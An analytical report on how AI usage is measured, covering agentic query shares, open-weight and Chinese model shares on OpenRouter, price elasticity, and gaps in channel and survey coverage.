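Personal use made up 55% of agentic queries, professional use 30% and education 16%. The most common task was help with course exercises, at 9%. Programming wasn't among the leading subtopics, although people in digital technology were the largest group of users. Programmers who want an agent for code have better tools than a browser. The data also excluded business customers, which lowered the share of professional use.

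A classifier assigned these labels, and it matched the checked labels for 1,000 queries 89% of the time on topic and 81% on task. The ranking of topics is therefore fairly reliable, but tasks with shares of 6% and 7% could be in the wrong order.

Yang and colleagues also report that the average user in the first group to get Comet made nine times as many agentic queries as the average user who got it at general release on 2 October. They connect this to the usual enthusiasm of early adopters. But the early group had access for 106 days of the study and the late group for only 21. If people used the agent at a constant rate while they had access, the average early user would have made a little under twice as many agentic queries per day.

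Comet is now a small part of the market. *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) reviews figures from the security company HUMAN, in which Comet made 3.6% of AI agents' web requests in October 2026. Meta's agent, Muse, made 59%, and Meta and OpenAI together made 89%. About 85% of the requests went to product and search pages. That share isn't directly comparable with Comet's 10% for shopping, which counts queries, because an agent may open 30 pages to answer one query, such as a request to find cheap running shoes.

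### A script and a supervised agent

The four notions differ most clearly in cases that people disagree about. Suppose an insurer runs a nightly script that sends 10,000 letters to a model, one per request, to extract the policy number, the date and the amount claimed. Nobody reads the results before they enter the database, and the model never chooses what to do next.

Suppose a programmer spends an afternoon with a coding agent that makes 300 tool calls. The programmer reviews each one, rejects some, and keeps changing the plan.

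| Measure | Insurer's script | Supervised coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that end in a tool call | None, or all if a tool sets the output format | Nearly all |
| Model steps per task | 1 | About 300 |
| Automation or augmentation | Automation (directive) | Probably augmentation (task iteration) |
| Autonomy from 1 to 5 | About 1 | Perhaps 2 or 3 |
| Person checks each step | No | Yes |

The script is more automated, while the coding agent takes more steps and makes more decisions. Whether the script does any tool calling depends on a formatting choice that doesn't affect the work. Yang and colleagues' 2025 definition would probably exclude the script, because the model only extracts information. It would probably include an agent that changed something in another application, however closely a person supervised it.

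The approvals would also make the supervised agent's run length a poor measure of how much work the programmer had left to it. If run length included the time Claude spent waiting for approval, the agent could appear to work for an hour when the programmer was at lunch for most of it. If each approval ended the turn, the afternoon would consist of hundreds of turns lasting a few seconds each.

The first place to look for AI acting without human checks is in scripts that call a model, rather than in the coding sessions that the word "agentic" usually suggests.

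### Is the median request part of an agent loop?

Aubakirova and colleagues concluded in December 2025 that the median request had become "part of a structured, agent-like loop". That would mean at least half of all requests belong to such loops. The study's evidence can't establish this, because its figures for reasoning models and tool calls are shares of tokens, not requests, and its request lengths are averages.

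OpenRouter's own later figures are evidence against the claim. If keys labeled agentic generated 8% of tokens in October 2025, they sent at most 8% of requests, assuming their requests were at least as long as other requests. The label may be too strict, since more than half of OpenRouter's tokens were for programming by late 2025 and some of those must have come from coding agents. But the label would have to exclude most agent traffic for the claim to be true.

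Counting calls gives a less one-sided answer. According to TeamDay's *OpenRouter COO*, a summary of an interview with OpenRouter's chief operating officer, the share of calls to Anthropic's models that ended in a tool request rose from under 5% to well over 25% in a year. The shortest loop has two calls, one that ends in a tool request and one that uses the result, so calls in loops can be at most twice as common as calls that end in a tool request. If 25% of calls ended in a tool request, between 25% and 50% would be in loops, and close to 28% if the average loop had ten calls.

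At rates above 25%, most use could just have been agentic, but only if most loops were very short, as when a chatbot looks up a football score. Anthropic's models were a favourable case, since they received more than 60% of spending on programming for most of the study period. Agents that put their commands in ordinary text would raise the number, but probably not enough to make most use agentic across all models on OpenRouter in 2025.

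Agentic keys might now send most requests. If they account for 76% of tokens, this is true as long as their average request is less than about 3.2 times as long as everyone else's. Aubakirova and colleagues found that programming prompts were three to four times as long as general ones. If the same ratio holds for agentic requests, they would make up between 44% and 51% of the total. But requests in the 30-step agent task were on average 29 times as long as those in the short chat, and at that ratio agentic keys would send only about 10% of requests.

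## How much use goes to open-weight models

Open-weight share is the fraction of a channel's tokens that open-weight models process. "Open" here refers only to the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

News reports often give the share of usage going to Chinese models rather than to open-weight models, because most of the popular open-weight models come from China. The two shares differ because some Chinese models are closed and some open-weight models come from other countries. One of the first two Qwen 3.5 models Alibaba released was open-weight and the other was closed, as the programmer Simon Willison noted. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which ranked ninth on OpenRouter in the week to 7 December 2026, is American and open-weight.

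Some models are hard to assign to a country. Wallstreetcn's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026) covers a review by the model library Hugging Face, which found that in the first seven months of 2026, most of the American open models with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) were adapted, compressed or converted versions of Chinese ones. Aubakirova and colleagues assign a model to the place where its developer works, so they would presumably count these as non-Chinese.

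In the study's averages for the year to November 2025, Chinese open-weight models had 13.0% of weekly tokens, other open-weight models had 13.7%, and closed models from outside China had about 70%. That leaves roughly 3% for closed Chinese models.

### From a third to about 70%

By late 2025, open-weight models accounted for about a third of OpenRouter's tokens, according to Aubakirova and colleagues. Most of the growth came from Chinese models, whose share of tokens rose from as little as 1.2% in one week of late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025.

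The 13% average understates how much Chinese models mattered by the end of that year, because it gives a quiet week in 2024 the same weight as a much busier one in 2025. In the study's token totals, the ten largest developers of open-weight models processed 33.8 trillion tokens, and the five Chinese developers among them accounted for 23.3 trillion, or 69%. In the weekly averages, Chinese models have 49% of open-weight use. Late growth probably explains most of this gap, though the totals also leave out smaller developers.

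Other estimates for the same period are lower. The venture capitalist Tunguz (2025) put the open-weight share at 22–25%. SnipVote's *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces* (2026), a pair of AI-written summaries of a Hugging Face blog post, gives 26.8% for about November 2025. The share stayed at roughly 30% for only a few months, although Aubakirova and colleagues thought the market had settled there.

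*OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* (2026), a tracker built on OpenRouter's daily counts, shows closed models leading open-weight models 60% to 40% in March 2026. By mid-June, open-weight models led 60% to 40%. In early June, Tunguz calculated an open-weight share of 69.1%. Tunguz counted the tokens of individually named models, while the tracker covers the ten largest developers and appears to classify each developer as a whole, which would put OpenAI's open-weight models on the closed side.

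The most recent share for the whole platform is 71.7%, which SnipVote attributes to Hugging Face's post of 16 November 2026.

| Period | What is measured | Share | Out of | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Open-weight | about 33% | All tokens | Aubakirova and colleagues |
| November 2025 | Open-weight | 26.8% | All tokens | SnipVote |
| January 2026 | Chinese | 22% | All tokens | CLSA |
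| March 2026 | Open-weight | 40% | Ten largest developers | *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* |
| Early June 2026 | Open-weight | 69.1% | Named models | Tunguz |
| Mid-June 2026 | Open-weight | 60% | Ten largest developers | *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* |
| September 2026 | Chinese | 65% | All tokens | CLSA |
| November 2026 | Open-weight | 71.7% | All tokens | SnipVote |

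### The week to 22 November 2026

For this week, Yicai Global reported 111.16 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 19.21 trillion for American ones, out of 210 trillion in total. The two national figures cover only the nine highest-ranked models, six Chinese and three American, so they don't show that American models had only 9% of the traffic.

If the sums covered every model, models from neither country would account for 79.6 trillion tokens, or 38% of the platform's tokens, whereas CLSA's September estimates leave only about 4% for the rest of the world.

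The same kind of figures for an earlier week can be fully accounted for by nine models, with nothing left for the hundreds of others on OpenRouter. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) reported that Chinese models processed 86.74 trillion tokens and American models 18.97 trillion in the week of 5–11 October. The top five models, all Chinese, processed 81.82 trillion, which leaves 4.92 trillion for other Chinese models. A single Chinese model in ninth place could account for that amount, since Claude Opus 5.5 was eighth with 5.02 trillion. Subtracting Opus from the American total leaves 13.95 trillion, a plausible amount for the two models in sixth and seventh place.

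OpenRouter's rankings support the same reading. The three American models in its top ten for the thirty days to 7 December (GPT-6 Luna, Claude Opus 5.5 and Nemotron 3 Ultra) processed 82.3 trillion tokens, or 19.2 trillion a week. The weekly figure almost equals Yicai Global's total for American models.

The week's figures therefore work out as follows:

- Chinese models had 85% of the tokens of the nine (111.16 ÷ 130.37).
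- They had at least 53% of all tokens (111.16 ÷ 210).
- American models had at least 9% of all tokens (19.21 ÷ 210).
- The other 38% belonged to models outside the top nine, whose countries the article doesn't give.

The true Chinese share could therefore be anywhere from 53% to 91%, and the American share from 9% to 47%. CLSA's September estimates, 65% Chinese and 31% American, fall well inside these ranges.

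Counting only the top nine models seems to have overstated the Chinese share of tokens by about ten percentage points in September. OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) listed seven Chinese models among the top nine for the week to 15 September, with 75% of the nine's tokens. CLSA estimated the Chinese share across all models that month at 65%.

Open-weight models also have a larger share of tokens among the top nine models than on the rest of the platform. If all six Chinese models in the November top nine were open-weight, Nemotron had about 4 trillion tokens, and the platform's overall open-weight share was 71.7%, then open-weight models had 88% of the top nine's tokens but only about 44% of the remaining tokens.

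Weekly growth rates based on the top nine models can be misleading too. Chu reported that Chinese use rose 51% in a week when the whole platform grew by 3.6%. The Chinese total rose by 29 trillion tokens and the platform's by only 6 trillion. Some of that rise probably came from models entering the top nine, since a model that climbs from tenth place to ninth adds its entire volume to its country's total. OpenRouter also ranks versions of a model separately. If customers switch from three old versions outside the top nine to a new one inside it, the total for the model's country rises even if they send no more tokens.

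The same problem probably explains some contradictory figures from early 2026. Gülen (2026), in *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter*, reported that Chinese models made up 61% of total consumption in February, but CLSA put their share at 22% in January. CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) gave 52% for April, up from 15% a year earlier, and stated that its series covered only the top nine.

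Chu cites a much lower figure for February, 6–13% of use on OpenRouter, while discussing CNBC's reporting on companies that adopt Chinese models. If that range describes companies, particularly American ones, it is compatible with CLSA's 22% for all customers. It is compatible with a 61% share of the whole platform only if companies were a small part of the traffic.

One model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash-1017, now has a large effect on all these figures. It processed 65 trillion tokens in the November week, or 31% of the total. Aubakirova and colleagues had described a fragmented market in late 2025, in which no open-weight model had more than about a quarter of open-weight tokens. If the platform's open-weight share was 71.7% and the DeepSeek model is open-weight, as DeepSeek's earlier ones are, it processed 43% of open-weight tokens that week. Without it, open-weight models would still have had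 59% of the remaining traffic.

### Why the share rose

Price is the most common explanation. SnipVote puts the average price of open-weight models at 28 cents per million input tokens and $1.62 per million output tokens, about a quarter of what closed models cost. Competition helps keep these prices low, because any company with suitable computers can offer an open-weight model. OpenRouter used to send most requests to the cheapest of these providers, but it recently began to weigh speed and reliability as well, according to its newsletter.

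But a lower price can't be the whole explanation. In CLSA's figures, the discount on Chinese models was about as large in January 2026 as in September, but most customers in January did not choose those models.

Better open-weight models probably made the discount worth taking. Mozilla found in September that the best open-weight model was only three points behind the best closed model on a capabilities index, at 60% of the price. *How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026) describes the Chinese model GLM 5.2 as a step change for open agents. The discount also matters more for agents, because a discount that saves a chatbot user a cent can save a company thousands of dollars on long tasks.

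Aubakirova and colleagues found that open-weight use jumped when developers released models such as DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, and stayed higher after the first weeks, which they saw as evidence of regular use rather than experiments. Tunguz also says each cluster of releases lifts use to a new plateau, even though the leading models keep changing. DeepSeek led at first, followed by MiniMax and Kimi, and then by models from Xiaomi, Alibaba and Tencent.

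Use of a new model can fall quickly after launch. Tencent's Hy4 flash, new in late November, processed 10.2 trillion tokens in the week to November 22. In the first week of December it processed 8.55 trillion, down 65% from the week before, so it must have processed about 24 trillion in the week between. Tencent's position would therefore have looked very different in a count taken at the peak than in one taken a week later.

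Nemotron 3 Ultra's place in the rankings comes from its free version, which processed 17.2 trillion tokens in the thirty days to 7 December. Gülen links giveaways to the rise of MiniMax M2.5, which reached 2.45 trillion tokens in one week of February. Free use doesn't show that people will pay for a model. Closed models benefit from giveaways too. Aubakirova and colleagues left xAI out of a chart on programming because the company had offered its model free for a time.

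A few agent apps send a large part of OpenRouter's traffic. In the September list of apps that let OpenRouter track their use, Hermes Agent, an open-source assistant that runs continuously, ranked first with 1.61 trillion tokens. That was more than twice as many as Claude Code in second place, and 35% of the top ten apps' tokens. One company's decision could therefore change the open-weight share noticeably. If an app with 10% of a marketplace's tokens switched its default from a closed model to an open-weight one, the open-weight share could rise by up to ten percentage points.

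### How strongly use responds to price

Aubakirova and colleagues concluded in 2025 that price had little effect on demand. They plotted each model's use against its average price, both on logarithmic scales, and the fitted line was nearly flat. A model that was 10% cheaper had only about 0.5–0.7% more use, an elasticity of around 0.06. OpenRouter's own measure of elasticity was far higher in 2026. It was 5.5 in the second quarter, which implies that a 10% price cut would raise use by 79%.

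The 2025 figure compares different models, so it doesn't show what would happen if one model became cheaper. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about 13 times as much per token as Gemini 2.0 Flash but had about 50% more use, presumably because customers thought it was better at their tasks.

Quality can hide even a strong response to price. Let P be a model's price, Q its use and q its quality, and suppose that

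ln Q = c − e ln P + gq,

where e is the true elasticity and g is the effect of quality on use. If better models cost more, quality rises with ln P at some rate s. A line fitted to price and use alone then has a slope of −e + gs. With a true elasticity of 2 and gs equal to 1.94, the slope would be −0.06, close to what the study found.

The later figures have a different weakness. If OpenRouter calculates elasticity from the platform's total tokens and average price, a shift towards cheaper models would look like a response to price cuts. Suppose customers use 100 tokens of a model that costs $1 per token, then add 100 tokens of another that costs 25 cents. Total use doubles and the average price falls from $1 to 62.5 cents, which implies an elasticity of about 1.5. But the customers may have added those tokens for a new task, and they might have used the cheaper model for it even at $1 per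 token.

CLSA's growth figures for Chinese models have the same problem. They imply that the average price fell by about 60% between January and September. The elasticity would be 4.6 if that fall caused all of the growth in tokens, but better models and the spread of agents would have raised use even at constant prices.

Economists have studied OpenRouter's data in more detail, but their studies predate the jump in open-weight share. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that new models gain users quickly, then level off within weeks. Some releases mainly took use from rival models, while others mainly added to total use. Many apps used several models at once. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer et al., 2025) estimated a short-run price elasticity just above 1. Use is therefore far more sensitive to price than the flat line suggests, but not sensitive enough for price cuts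 to raise spending much.

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, asked why customers were not switching to open-weight models. Closed models had about 80% of tokens at roughly six times the price. Nagle and Yue estimated that average prices would fall by more than 70% if customers moved from closed models to open-weight ones that were both cheaper and better on benchmarks. Their explanations included switching costs and concerns about trust. If Nagle and Yue were right, much of the change in 2026 could be customers acting on a price difference that had existed for some time, which would also fit the constant discount in CLSA's figures.

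DeepSeek raised its list prices on 16 August 2026, and according to Mozilla, output prices went up by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6. The increase was a rough test of how much demand for its models depends on price. Usage of DeepSeek's models in the top ten rose from 23.8 trillion tokens in the week to 15 September to 80.4 trillion in the week to 22 November. Chu quotes an analyst who sees the growth as a sign that customers value the models for more than their price.

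The test is weaker than it looks because the price increase applied to DeepSeek's latest flagship models, while its growth came from new versions of the cheaper Flash line. Other companies can also host DeepSeek's open-weight models and charge less. A better test would follow a single model version before and after a change in the price customers actually paid, and compare it with similar models whose prices stayed the same.

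### Other measures of open-weight use

The closest comparison to OpenRouter is another marketplace, Vercel's AI Gateway. Kitson reported that open-weight models processed 56% of its tokens in August 2026, so the shift towards open weights is not unique to OpenRouter. But both services sell to developers who want to choose among many models, so Vercel's figures are weak evidence about companies that buy everything from one supplier.

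Surveys count people rather than tokens. In the developer survey that Mozilla ran with the research firm SlashData in 2026, 79% of respondents used open models and 71% used closed ones. Half used both, 29% used only open models, and 21% used only closed ones. Even if every respondent used the same number of tokens, the open share of tokens could be anywhere from 29% to 79%, depending on how those who used both divided their tokens between the two.

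Open models reached production, meaning a product or service in regular operation, 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. A survey can therefore show wide adoption of open models while companies still send most of their everyday traffic to closed ones. Developers most often named the cost of infrastructure as an obstacle (27%), followed by security, privacy or compliance (26%). Only 17% said the models did not perform well enough.

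Large cloud companies could fill much of this gap, but Lambert has not seen Amazon or Microsoft publish a breakdown of use by type of model. Lambert relies instead on disclosures from Baseten, Fireworks and Together AI, which specialise in running open models for customers. Lambert calls existing measures of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise".

Those disclosures suggest that OpenRouter carries only a small part of open-weight use. In November 2026, Fireworks said it was serving more than 40 trillion tokens a day to customised versions of models. OpenRouter carried about 30 trillion a day that month, for open and closed models together. Lambert expects Fireworks' total to be well above 100 trillion a day. Fireworks' own figure comes from its marketing and covers only one part of its business, but even a much lower number would make it a larger channel for open models than OpenRouter.

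Hugging Face's download counts can't show what share of AI use goes to open-weight models, but they do show which open models people choose. Stan (2026) reports in *Hugging Face CEO* that Chinese models account for 41% of downloads. Chinese models make up a far larger share of open-weight use on OpenRouter, since Nemotron was the only non-Chinese open-weight model in the top ten there in early December.

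The two figures differ partly because people tend to download smaller models than they rent. Wallstreetcn reports that, among models of known size, those with under a billion parameters make up 83% of all downloads in Hugging Face's history, and those with over 100 billion make up 1%. The leading models on OpenRouter are mostly much bigger. Downloads also go almost entirely to a few repositories, with 1.5% of them receiving 99.2% of downloads. An automated system that downloads a popular small model again each time it restarts would raise the download count without adding a user.

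### Does OpenRouter show where developers are heading?

OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, sometimes by changing a single line of code. Companies with annual contracts or software built around one supplier may have the same preferences but take longer to act on them. If so, OpenRouter's data would show early what other customers will do later, and Vercel's figures and the growth at Fireworks are consistent with this.

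Long agent prompts don't fully explain the rise in open-model use. Mozilla found that DeepSeek passed Google in number of text requests on OpenRouter on 3 August 2026, after Google had led for 51 weeks. August was the first month in which an open model led by requests as well as by tokens.

The opposing argument is that a marketplace attracts the customers most likely to choose open models. A company that wants only Claude can buy it from Anthropic, while one that wants to compare ten providers of a DeepSeek model has good reason to use OpenRouter. The open-weight share on OpenRouter can therefore be much higher than the share across all channels. In late 2025, OpenRouter handled a trillion tokens a day, a third of them for open-weight models, while OpenAI's API alone handled 8.6 trillion. If nearly all of OpenAI's tokens were for closed models, the open-weight share of the two channels combined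 was about 3%.

A constant bias of this kind would distort the level but not the trend. However, the mix of customers changes. On 16 November 2026, Hugging Face began sending its customers' requests for language models through OpenRouter (Hanouti, Mustar and colleagues, 2026, *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces*). Those customers come specifically for open-weight models, so OpenRouter's open-weight share may rise even if nobody changes model. The 71.7% figure appeared in that announcement, so it can't include much of this traffic, but later figures will.

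OpenRouter is therefore better evidence about developers who compare models than about AI use as a whole. The size and timing of the change in 2026 leave little doubt that many of these developers moved to open-weight models. But spending shifted less than token use, since CLSA found that Chinese models still had only 30% of spending in September.

Marketplace data can also understate the use of open-weight models, especially small ones. Aubakirova and colleagues found that models with fewer than 15 billion parameters were losing share among open-weight models on OpenRouter. They warned that people often run such models on their own computers, so total use of small models could have grown at the same time. Marketplace data also misses models that run on phones, as in Mozilla's example of farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without any signal.

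## Whose use is missing from the data

A marketplace, a chat app and a coding tool attract different customers, so a share measured on one of them may be wrong for AI use as a whole. The largest possible error can be calculated from a dataset's coverage, which is the part of all AI use that it could have recorded.

### What one channel's share can prove

Suppose channel i carries a fraction wᵢ of all tokens, and Chinese models process a fraction sᵢ of that channel's tokens. Their share of all tokens is then

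S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + …,

where the weights add up to 1. If only one channel publishes figures, with weight w and share s, all other use has weight 1 − w and an unknown share u, so S = ws + (1 − w)u. Since u must lie between 0 and 1,

ws ≤ S ≤ ws + (1 − w).

CLSA estimated that Chinese models made up 65% of use on OpenRouter in September 2026 (s). With an illustrative 10% for OpenRouter's share of all use (w), the overall share of Chinese models would be 6.5% if nobody elsewhere used them and 96.5% if everybody elsewhere used only them.

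The range is 1 − w wide, whatever s is. OpenRouter could publish every request it has handled and the range would stay the same, because the uncertainty comes from traffic that OpenRouter never carried. A publisher would have to see 90% of all use to narrow the range to ten percentage points.

Anything narrower needs an assumption or a figure for use elsewhere.

| What is known or assumed about use elsewhere | Range for the overall share |
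|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.5–96.5% |
| The share is no higher than on OpenRouter | 6.5–65% |
| The share is within 20 points of OpenRouter's | 47–83% |
| One other channel has 40% of all use and a share of 5% | 8.5–58.5% |
| The share is the same as on OpenRouter | 65% |

Quoting 65% as the market share of Chinese models assumes that customers everywhere choose as OpenRouter's do. The share may be lower on other channels, since OpenRouter attracts people who compare prices. But 65% is not a safe upper limit, because Chinese developers also run their own platforms for customers in China, where the share is presumably close to 100%. Figures from another large channel are the safest way to narrow the range.

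Trends can also mislead, because each source's share of total use changes over time. Suppose open-weight models have 70% of tokens on a marketplace and 5% everywhere else, and neither figure changes. If the marketplace grows from 5% to 10% of all use, the overall open-weight share rises from 8.3% to 11.5%, but someone who saw only the marketplace data would report no change.

### How large the channels are

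Google and OpenAI sometimes give token totals, usually per minute, in earnings calls and funding announcements. Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) put customers' direct API use of Google's own models at seven billion tokens a minute, or about 10 trillion a day. Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) put the company's model APIs at 22 billion a minute, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reported nearly 32 billion in October. OpenAI reported more than 15 billion a minute for its own APIs in March 2026.

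| Channel | Date | Tokens a day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's API | October 2025 | 10 trillion | Alphabet |
| OpenAI's API | October 2025 | 8.6 trillion | Aubakirova and colleagues |
| OpenRouter | Late November 2025 | 1 trillion | Aubakirova and colleagues |
| OpenAI's API | March 2026 | 22 trillion | OpenAI |
| Google's API | October 2026 | 46 trillion | Rijo |
| OpenRouter | October 2026 | 25 trillion | EconoTimes |

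Microsoft told investors in July 2025 that its Foundry service had processed more than 500 trillion tokens in a year, or about 1.4 trillion a day. This figure is too old to compare with those from 2026.

In late 2025, OpenRouter carried about 5% of the combined traffic of OpenRouter, Google's API and OpenAI's API. Its 2026 share depends on a guess about OpenAI's API traffic. If that traffic doubled between March and October, as Google's roughly did over the same two quarters, it reached about 43 trillion tokens a day, and OpenRouter's share was 22%. Including Fireworks' 40 trillion tokens a day lowers that share to 16%. The totals overlap a little because OpenRouter passes some requests to Google and OpenAI.

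The data leaves out Anthropic's API, Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, chat apps, self-hosted models and the platforms inside China. Including each of these would lower the percentages, so they are closer to a ceiling on w than to an estimate, and the illustrative 10% is more likely to be too high than too low.

OpenRouter has also grown much faster than the larger channels. It grew 29-fold in a year, while Google's API traffic grew less than fivefold in the year to October 2026.

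The choice of which channels to include can affect an estimate more than the figures for each channel. Suppose open-weight models have 70% of OpenRouter's tokens, all of Fireworks' and none of Google's or OpenAI's. Open-weight models' share of the combined tokens is then 37% if Fireworks is included and 16% if it isn't.

The weight given to each dataset also depends on whether it is measured in users or tokens. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in March 2026, and OpenRouter had a little over five million developers a few months earlier. By number of accounts, OpenRouter was about half a percent of ChatGPT's size. But if all 900 million people had one of the short chats described earlier every day, they would use only 5 trillion tokens a day, less than a quarter of the daily traffic on OpenAI's API in March. A dataset can therefore cover most AI users but little of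 the computing, or the reverse.

### Contracts, clouds, subscriptions and private servers

A bank that buys directly from OpenAI under contract has no reason to go through a marketplace, so marketplace data leaves out its use. The ChatGPT studies leave it out too, because they cover only consumer plans. Yet OpenAI reported that businesses brought in more than 40% of its revenue in March 2026, and it expected revenue from businesses to match revenue from consumers by the end of the year.

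Some large companies run their own routers. Asplund's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* distinguishes marketplaces such as OpenRouter from public gateways such as Vercel's and from private routers behind company firewalls. A company with a private router may switch between models as often as OpenRouter's customers do, but the record of those choices stays inside the company.

It is unclear whether OpenAI's total for "our APIs" includes requests made through other companies' cloud platforms. The documentation site that includes OpenAI's *Changelog* lists Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud as ways to use the company's models. In September 2026, OpenAI and AWS launched a service for running agents inside Bedrock, which could move some of the longest sessions there.

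**Subscriptions.** Subscribers pay a flat fee, so their tokens appear in neither API totals nor spending per token. The heaviest users have the most to gain from a flat fee, and OpenAI now sells them a $500 plan with 25 times the allowance of its basic paid plan. 凤凰网's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), a Chinese account of the company's developer conference, also describes a login that lets people spend their ChatGPT allowance inside 16 partners' products. If a coding tool had been buying access to GPT models through OpenRouter and its users switched to this login, OpenAI's share on OpenRouter would fall even though the same people were doing the same work with the same models.

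**Self-hosting** leaves almost no public data except download counts. Google reported more than 900 million downloads of Gemma, its family of open models small enough to run on personal devices. If one download in a thousand were a working copy that processed a million tokens a day, Gemma would handle 0.9 trillion tokens a day, nearly as much as all of OpenRouter in late 2025. At one in a hundred, it would handle 9 trillion, and we can't tell from the download count which figure is more likely.

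Customers who forbid logging are missing from some figures but not others. OpenRouter can count their tokens from its metadata, but its task labels cover only customers who agreed to share data. OpenAI has announced an option that checks requests for safety without storing their content. Such an option protects hospitals and law firms but makes their conversations harder to study.

Government use is hard to see for similar reasons. Perplexity's study of its browser agent excluded government customers, and an agency that runs a model on an isolated network sends no usage data to any provider that publishes figures.

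### AI companies' own use

The people who build AI models are among their heaviest users, and they often work with models that nobody outside their company can buy. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) is a rare disclosure of this use. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. OpenAI estimates that when its agents received research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they completed 46% without help, up from 23% in March. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

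The 30-step agent task worked out earlier cost about 41 cents per million tokens with a perfect cache. At that price, $2,400 a day buys 5.9 billion tokens, and a thousand such researchers would use 5.9 trillion a day, nearly a quarter of OpenRouter's October average. With models that cost five times as much, they would use 1.2 trillion, which is still more than OpenRouter's entire daily traffic in late 2025. These estimates are rough because the headcount and the prices are assumptions.

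Internal use has also grown quickly. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the median researcher's output tokens rose 56-fold between November 2025 and June 2026, doubling about every five weeks. Emberson found a similar recent growth rate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, which values researchers' use at API prices.

Most of this use happens in Codex rather than ChatGPT. The average OpenAI engineer generated 99% of their output tokens with Codex, and the average lawyer or recruiter more than 85%. OpenAI's Signals dataset excludes Codex, so it would miss nearly all of an engineer's output even if it covered the company's staff. Employees elsewhere surely rely on Codex less, but the figures show that a chat dataset can miss nearly all of a person's AI output once they move to an agent.

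A single user can account for a very large amount of usage. TechNews' *奧特曼曝 OpenAI 內部 token 用量冠軍，每月消耗 1,000 億 token* (2026) reported that OpenAI's heaviest internal user uses about 100 billion tokens a month. That is as many tokens as about 18 million of the short chats, or 0.3% of all the tokens OpenRouter carried in January 2026.

### Selection within the samples

Even within a channel, a sample can misrepresent the customers. Aubakirova and colleagues relied on task labels from customers who had opted in for a discount, and random sampling among those customers doesn't correct for how they differ from the others. Suppose programming makes up 40% of a platform's prompts, and 20% of programming prompts come from customers who opt in, compared with 10% of other prompts. Programming would then make up 57% of the sample. The bias could equally run the other way, because companies with secret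 code have good reason to refuse the discount.

The study also excludes "Others", the category for prompts that fit no main heading, from most of its analyses, which raises every remaining category's share. If "Others" held 30% of tokens, a use with half of the remaining tokens would have 35% of the total. The finding that programming reached more than half of tokens could therefore overstate its share of all traffic, and readers would need the size of "Others" to correct it.

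Besides misplacing some use by multinationals that pay from one account, billing addresses give the location of the customer, who is often not the person using the model. If an Irish company builds a language-learning app on OpenRouter and sells it in 40 countries, every lesson is counted as Irish. More than half of OpenRouter's use is billed to addresses outside the United States, but the share that comes from people outside the United States could be higher or lower.

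A sample of billions of requests can also depend on very few customers. If customer j accounts for a fraction pⱼ of the tokens, the effective number of customers is

N = 1/(p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …).

If 100 customers each use the same number of tokens, the effective number of customers, N, is 100. If one account uses 22% of the tokens and thousands of small accounts share the rest, N is about 21. The platform's averages can then swing about as much as they would with 21 equal customers whose usage changes independently. Publishers could report N without naming any customer, and it would be a better guide to the reliability of those averages than the total number of tokens.

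The recent change in how OpenRouter chooses providers also distorts the data. It moves traffic between the companies that run the models, and it can change the price customers pay and therefore each model's share of spending. It doesn't directly affect models' token shares, because customers still choose the model. It can also affect Anthropic's Economic Index, which loses any Claude requests that OpenRouter starts sending to Amazon instead of Anthropic.

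### Who answered Anthropic's survey

Anthropic's survey from spring 2026 shows how far one company's users can differ from the public. Women made up only 12% of the respondents whom Anthropic linked to usage data. Their share of all Claude users may differ, because only some of the randomly invited users chose to answer, and the analysis dropped anyone with fewer than five sessions between mid-May and early June. That cutoff would have excluded women who use Claude only occasionally.

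Besides the gap of 7.3 percentage points in automated sessions, the women in the sample had a 6.3-point lower share of sessions in Claude Code than men in similar occupations, and they spent more active time in chat.

Raising women from 12% to 50% of the sample would lower the average automated share by 0.38 × 7.3, or 2.8 points, and Claude Code's share by 2.4 points. Both changes are small next to the 28-point gap in automation between Anthropic's API and its app in August 2025. The calculation assumes that women who don't yet use Claude would use it as current female users do, which is doubtful because early users of a technical product tend to resemble each other.

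Weighting works less well for occupations. To match the US workforce, each respondent in computing would have to count for about an eighth as much, and each driver, cook or builder for far more. But the survey reached few drivers, cooks and builders, and those who answered may not be typical. These workers are also scarce in Claude's sessions, so usage data can't fill the gap.

Unlike most conversation samples, the linked data don't give the heaviest users outsized weight. Anthropic drew at most 20 sessions per person, so someone with 500 sessions had no more influence than someone with 20. An ordinary random sample of conversations would give the heavier user 25 times the weight.

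### Publishers' interests and what outsiders can check

Every major publisher of usage data has a financial interest in how the results look. The investment firm a16z, which co-wrote *State of AI*, owns a stake in OpenRouter. It was also among the firms that co-led an OpenAI funding round with SoftBank, according to *OpenAI raises USD $122 billion in record AI funding* (Tarre, 2026). These interests don't all favour the same result. Evidence that customers are moving to open-weight models helps a marketplace that sells many of them, but not a company that sells closed ones.

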